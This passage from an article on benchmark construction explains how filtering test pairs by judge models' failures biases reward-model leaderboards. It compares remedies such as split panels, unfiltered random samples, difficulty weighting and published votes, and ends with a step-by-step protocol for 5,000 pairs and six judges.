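The own-vote effect explains little of the gap at the top, since it lowered the strongest filter model's score by less than a point. Removing easy questions matters more. On the final questions, the best model leads the weakest listed filter model, Llama-3.3-70B, by 45 points. Even if the best model also got all 969 dropped questions right, it would score 94.7% on the full set, against 66.2% for Llama-3.3-70B, a gap of about 28 points. On the group's examination questions, which were not chosen because models failed them, the best score is 30 points above Llama-3.3-70B's.

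Changes in scoring can also look like changes in ability. Until 14 October, when a model didn't give its answer in the requested format, the leaderboard used a guess based on the surrounding text. Huang and colleagues then corrected this, and 185 of the 215 published scores changed, 49 by more than ten points. In an earlier test, rewording one example in the prompt raised Mistral-Large-675B's score from 58.2% to 83.9%, because the model had been copying the wrong set of answer letters. Scores from different dates are comparable only if the prompt and the scoring rule stayed the same.

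Huang and colleagues distinguish two lifetimes for a test of this kind. Its discriminative lifetime is how long it can still separate models, and its calibration lifetime is how long a statement such as "models score between 47% and 75%" remains true. They estimate the calibration lifetime at about six weeks. They expect the discriminative lifetime to be much longer, since scores still span 91 points, or 66 among models that format their answers correctly.

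Weak models account for much of the wide spread, so it is a poor guide to differences at the top of the leaderboard. But the eight models above 85% cover a range of up to 6.6 points, and the sampling error at 90% accuracy on 1,696 questions is only about 0.7 points, so some of the differences among them could be reliable.

### Which claims of progress hold up

Gains are least reliable when measured from the score of a model that was used to filter the test pairs. The 37-point gap between ChatGPT and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reflects which models voted in 2023 as much as how far judges have improved. The rise of at least 49 points from Qwen2-VL-7B to the reward model based on it has the same problem, although much of that improvement is real.

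Comparisons between two outside models are more reliable. The 2024 Gemma-based Skywork model makes 64% fewer errors than GPT-4o on Chat Hard, and BaseReward makes 46% fewer than Gemini 1.5 Pro on VL-RewardBench. Both leads are about 15 points, which is far too large to be sampling error. The newer models are clearly better at judging pairs like those in the two benchmarks, even if part of the gain comes from training on similar material.

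Neither result supports a claim about judging in general. On Multimodal RewardBench, BaseReward makes only 3% fewer errors than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the Skywork model is below chance on RM-Bench's hardest pairs. The evidence is stronger for the second-generation Skywork models, which improved on seven benchmarks, in chat training and on private human comparisons. For the version trained on 26 million pairs, some of that evidence could not have leaked from a public test set.

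## Ways to build and report filtered sets with less bias

A builder can deal with filtering bias by changing the filter, publishing more about it, or making the test hard in some other way. Each remedy deals with only part of the problem, but a builder can combine most of them.

### Changing who votes

Adding filter models shrinks the own-vote penalty from several points on a panel of eight to about one point or less on the largest panels Li simulated. It helps much less when one model line holds many seats on the panel. It also requires many more verdicts, with a panel of 64 judges having to produce 640,000 for 5,000 pairs shown in both orders. Under a unanimous rule, a panel that large would also leave a larger share of wrong labels.

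Spreading the seats over more model lines protects relatives better, though the gain in Li's experiment was less than a point. In six of the seven comparisons, the non-voting models from the lines that gained seats lost between 0.05 and 0.26 points. Li didn't test whether spreading the seats produces a better ranking.

Strong judges from different developers can also fail many of the same pairs, so choosing models by developer doesn't ensure that their errors differ. Before settling on a panel, a builder can compare the candidates' votes and, if two judges nearly always fail together, replace one of them.

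Leaving the filter models off the leaderboard needs no extra computing, but it doesn't correct the bias in related models' scores. It also leaves readers without scores for the filter models, which matters if those include the judges most people use. Older or smaller models are therefore a natural choice for the filter panel. They can be effective filters, as the large drop in Gemini's scores on VL-RewardBench showed.

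### Choosing pairs with one half of the models and scoring the other half

A builder who also wants to rank the filter models can split them into two groups, A and B. The builder uses group A's failures to select pairs for scoring group B, and group B's failures to select pairs for scoring group A. That way, no model is scored on pairs that its own failures helped select.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used this kind of split on five multiple-choice benchmarks, though they didn't select questions by failure. They wanted to know whether close rankings depend on questions that suit particular model families. ("DIF" in the title stands for differential item functioning, which means that a question favours one group over another of equal ability.)

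They split the accounts that had published the models into two halves. They used the answers from one half's models to estimate how much each question favoured some families over others. Within each group of questions on the same subject and of similar difficulty, they kept the 50% with the smallest family differences. They scored the other half's models on those questions, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

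The overall rankings barely changed, but models with close scores often swapped places. On four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47% of model pairs from different families that had scored within one point of each other changed order. Random selections of questions with the same subjects and difficulty typically reversed 11 to 25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the chosen questions reversed no more pairs than random ones. No family gained on every benchmark. Zheng and Yang don't present their selected questions as a better measure of ability, so the result is mainly a reason not to trust leads of less than a point.

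Estimating family differences in this way takes hundreds of models, but a split by failure needs only a few. Li points out that splitting the models by owner could put related models from different owners in opposite halves, so a model may still be tested on pairs that a related model helped to select. Splitting by model line avoids this, but unrelated models can still share errors.

The builder also scores the two groups on different pairs, so a judge in group A can't be ranked directly against one in group B. The builder can still compare them by scoring outside models on both sets. If one judge beats the outside models' average by 8 points on its set and another beats it by 2 points on the other set, the first is probably better. The comparison is inexact because scores may be more spread out on one set than on the other.

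### Medium-difficulty pairs and repeated filtering

Suppose a panel has six judges and the builder keeps only the pairs that two, three or four of them get right. This drops the pairs that every judge fails, where wrong labels tend to collect. But a judge's own vote can still decide whether a pair is kept. If only one of the other five judges is right, a right vote from the sixth brings the pair into the test and adds a success to that judge's score. If four of the others are right, a right vote removes the pair, and the judge loses that success. The two effects partly cancel, but how far depends on the votes, so a builder should check.

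A test built this way probably won't stay useful for as long, because it leaves out the pairs that all six judges fail. Only a better judge could get some of those pairs right, so later models have less room to improve their scores.

When a test becomes too easy for new models, the builder can use them to filter the candidate pool again. This makes the test hard again, but new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. In the earlier example, the later model M scored 70% on the pairs that F had failed. If the builder now keeps the 100 candidate pairs that M fails instead, and F fails 60 of them, M scores 0% and F scores 40%. M appears to have lost 70 points and F to have gained 40, although neither model has changed.

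Scoring every model on the new version doesn't solve this, because M now has the penalty that F had before. A builder who filters again should keep one set of pairs, preferably chosen at random, the same in every version and measure progress on that set. The labels on the new pairs also need a more careful check, because filtering with more accurate models leaves a larger share of wrong labels.

### What to publish with the scores

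Marking the filter models on the leaderboard takes almost no work. Li recommends reporting them and models from the same lines separately from the rest, and stating whether the scored outputs are the same ones used as votes. If they are, and the rule is a simple threshold, readers know that a model's own vote can't have raised its score.

The mark should cover every role a model played in building the test set. On the OpenTWBench leaderboard, Huang and colleagues flag gpt-oss-120b as having a possible advantage because it drafted the questions. But gpt-oss-120b also voted in the filter, which lowered its score by about 2.4 points.

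Publishing the votes lets readers correct the scores, while a mark only warns them. A full release would include the exact model versions and prompts, the voting rule, the treatment of ties, and every vote on every candidate pair. Votes on discarded pairs matter as much as votes on kept ones, because with both, anyone can rebuild the kept set with an outside model in place of a filter model and calculate the own-vote penalty directly. Li couldn't do this for MMLU-Pro because its votes aren't available.

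Publishing everything makes it easier for test pairs to leak into training data. A builder can publish all the votes but keep some of the texts private. Other developers would then have to ask the builder to test their models on those pairs.

An unfiltered random sample shows how models compare before filtering. The builder must draw it from the whole candidate pool, since the discarded pairs alone would favour the filter models. With 500 pairs, the standard error is about 1.8 points at 80% accuracy. Checking every label once takes about nine hours at the 65 seconds per pair that VL-RewardBench's reviewers needed. Such a sample can't rank judges that all score around 95%, which is usually why the builder filtered. But it can reveal a gap that filtering probably created, as it did for InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

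A claim about difficulty should also include a date and the names of the models it is based on. Huang and colleagues now describe their questions as moderately hard for the models available in August 2026. They publish a difficulty record for each question so others can select a harder subset without writing new questions.

### Hard tests that don't depend on judges' failures

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies the style of the answers to make the test hard. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one, and GPT-4o wrote nearly all of them. Each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The table shows how often one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, chose the right answer on chat prompts.

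| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer short | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Right answer detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Right answer formatted | 100.0% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

The model usually picks the right answer when both are short, but almost never when only the wrong one is detailed. Accuracy averages 72% when the styles match, 93% when the right answer has the more elaborate style, and 19% when the wrong one does. The grid therefore shows that elaborate style sways the model, while a filter shows only that the model failed.

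It also shows differences that a single average hides. In 2024, the original Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B outscored Nemotron-340B-Reward overall, 70.1% to 69.5%, but scored only 46.6% to Nemotron's 56.1% on comparisons where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

No reward model voted on which pairs to keep, so there is no own-vote penalty. But Liu and colleagues kept a coding or mathematics prompt only if GPT-4o had produced both a right and a wrong answer to it, so GPT-4o's failures still influenced the set. The method tests only the biases that its designers thought of. Shortening an answer can also make it worse. The one-sentence escargot recipe, for example, may be worse than the detailed answer labelled wrong.

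Another way to find hard items is to look for ones that people disagree on. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell from a recording if an AI agent using a computer had completed its task. Three people labelled each of the 1,128 recordings and disagreed on 282. Senior reviewers discussed those cases and settled the labels.

The challenge set, OSReward-Hard, comes mostly from recordings that annotators disagreed on. Reviewers re-examined 373 candidates, corrected 18 labels and kept 284 recordings. At least 91 of the candidates must have come from outside that group, so human disagreement wasn't the only criterion. All 27 judges scored 20 to 43 points lower on this set than on the full one, which suggests that recordings people disagree on are often hard for models too.

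Part of the drop occurred because Sun and colleagues deliberately raised the share of failed tasks from 57% to 70%, which hurts lenient judges and helps strict ones. GPT-5.2 rose from 15th place on the full set to joint fourth on the hard one, although it accepted only 30% of the successful recordings. A judge that rejected everything would score 69.7%, as much as the best model. Sun and colleagues therefore also report the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, which is 53.8% for GPT-5.2. Preference pairs avoid this problem because every pair contains one better and one worse answer.

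Human selection is slow. Labelling and review took about 800 hours to produce a final set of 1,019 recordings, or about 47 minutes for each one. A pair of short answers takes much less time to check than a recording, which can have up to 100 steps.

RewardBench 2 gets much of its difficulty from using more wrong answers per prompt. A model that ranks the right answer above any single wrong answer 80% of the time will rank it above all three only 51% of the time if its errors are independent. Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts and cut them to 1,865 through manual checks and other filtering. Their main account of this process doesn't mention keeping items because reward models fail them.

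Other models did affect which items were included. In the factuality section, Malik and colleagues labelled an answer only if two language models agreed in judging it. This could favour those two models and their relatives, the opposite of an own-vote penalty. In the mathematics section, each question needed one right answer and three wrong ones from models' ordinary attempts. A question that every model answered correctly could not qualify, so the set still depends on which models wrote the answers.

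### Reporting accuracy by difficulty

A single average depends on the mix of easy and hard items as well as on the model. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, make this explicit by treating a benchmark as a distribution of items over a difficulty scale. With a few difficulty groups instead of a continuous scale, the score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, a_k,$$

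where $w_k$ is the share of items in group $k$ and $a_k$ is the model's accuracy on them. Suppose one judge gets 95% of easy pairs and 40% of hard pairs right, while another gets 90% and 55%. If 80% of the pairs are easy, the first judge leads by 84% to 83%. If only 20% are easy, the second leads by 62% to 51%. Publishing both accuracies lets readers apply the mix they expect in their own work.

Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulty for 25 benchmarks in fields from mathematics to medicine and found that the items in 10 of them were spread very unevenly over the difficulty range. Adversarial filtering deliberately creates this kind of uneven spread.

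The bias can return if the models that define difficulty are also scored. If a pair counts as hard when F fails it, F will score 0% on the hard pairs. For MMLU questions, Li took the difficulty estimates for each group of models from models outside that group.

Weights can also correct the overall score. In the example with F and N, suppose the builder keeps all 200 pairs that F failed and adds a random 100 of the 800 that F got right, each counting eight times. F gets none of the 200 right and all of the 100, which counts as 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. N gets 80 of the 200 right and about 90 of the 100, which counts as 80 + 720, or about 80%. The two models are tied, as they were on the candidate pool.

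Weighting removes the bias in any model's total score, whether or not the model voted, because the weights restore the pool's original mix. Zheng and Yang used similar weights to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty. But N's weighted score has a sampling error of about 2.2 points, compared with 1.9 for a plain random sample of 300 pairs.

### A protocol for 5,000 pairs and six judges

Suppose a builder has 5,000 candidate pairs and six judges, and wants to rank those judges alongside other models. The following procedure combines several of the remedies that need fewer resources.

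1. Set aside 500 pairs at random as the unfiltered sample, which leaves 4,500 to filter.
2. Run all six judges on all 5,000 pairs in both orders. Save the 60,000 verdicts with the model versions, prompts and dates. Count a pair as a failure only if the judge prefers the rejected answer both times, so that position bias alone can't keep a pair in the test.
3. Divide the judges into two panels of three. Put judges from the same model line in the same panel, along with any others whose failures overlap heavily on the random sample.
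4. From the 4,500 pairs, build set A from those that at least two judges in panel A fail, and set B in the same way from panel B. If each judge fails 20% of the pairs, each set will have about 470 pairs if the failures are independent, and 900 if the three judges always fail together.
5. Mix both sets with the random sample and have people check the labels without knowing how the judges voted. At 65 seconds per pair, one pass takes roughly 26 to 42 hours. If a reviewer changes an answer, run the judges on the new text and apply the rule again.
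6. Score panel A's judges on set B and panel B's judges on set A. Score outside models on both sets, and every model on the random sample. Use the random sample to compare judges from different panels.
7. Publish the rule, the votes and the date, and mark the six judges and their relatives on the leaderboard.

Each set still reflects the quirks of only three judges, so an outside model that shares their mistakes will lose points on it. If the model ranks near the top on set A but near the bottom on set B, and sampling error can't explain the difference, its rank probably depends on the choice of panel. The builder should report both results instead of averaging them.

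If the six judges don't need to be ranked, the builder can use them as a single panel instead of splitting them, and leave them off the leaderboard. Every other model then gets the same test set, but the builder loses the check that a second panel provides.
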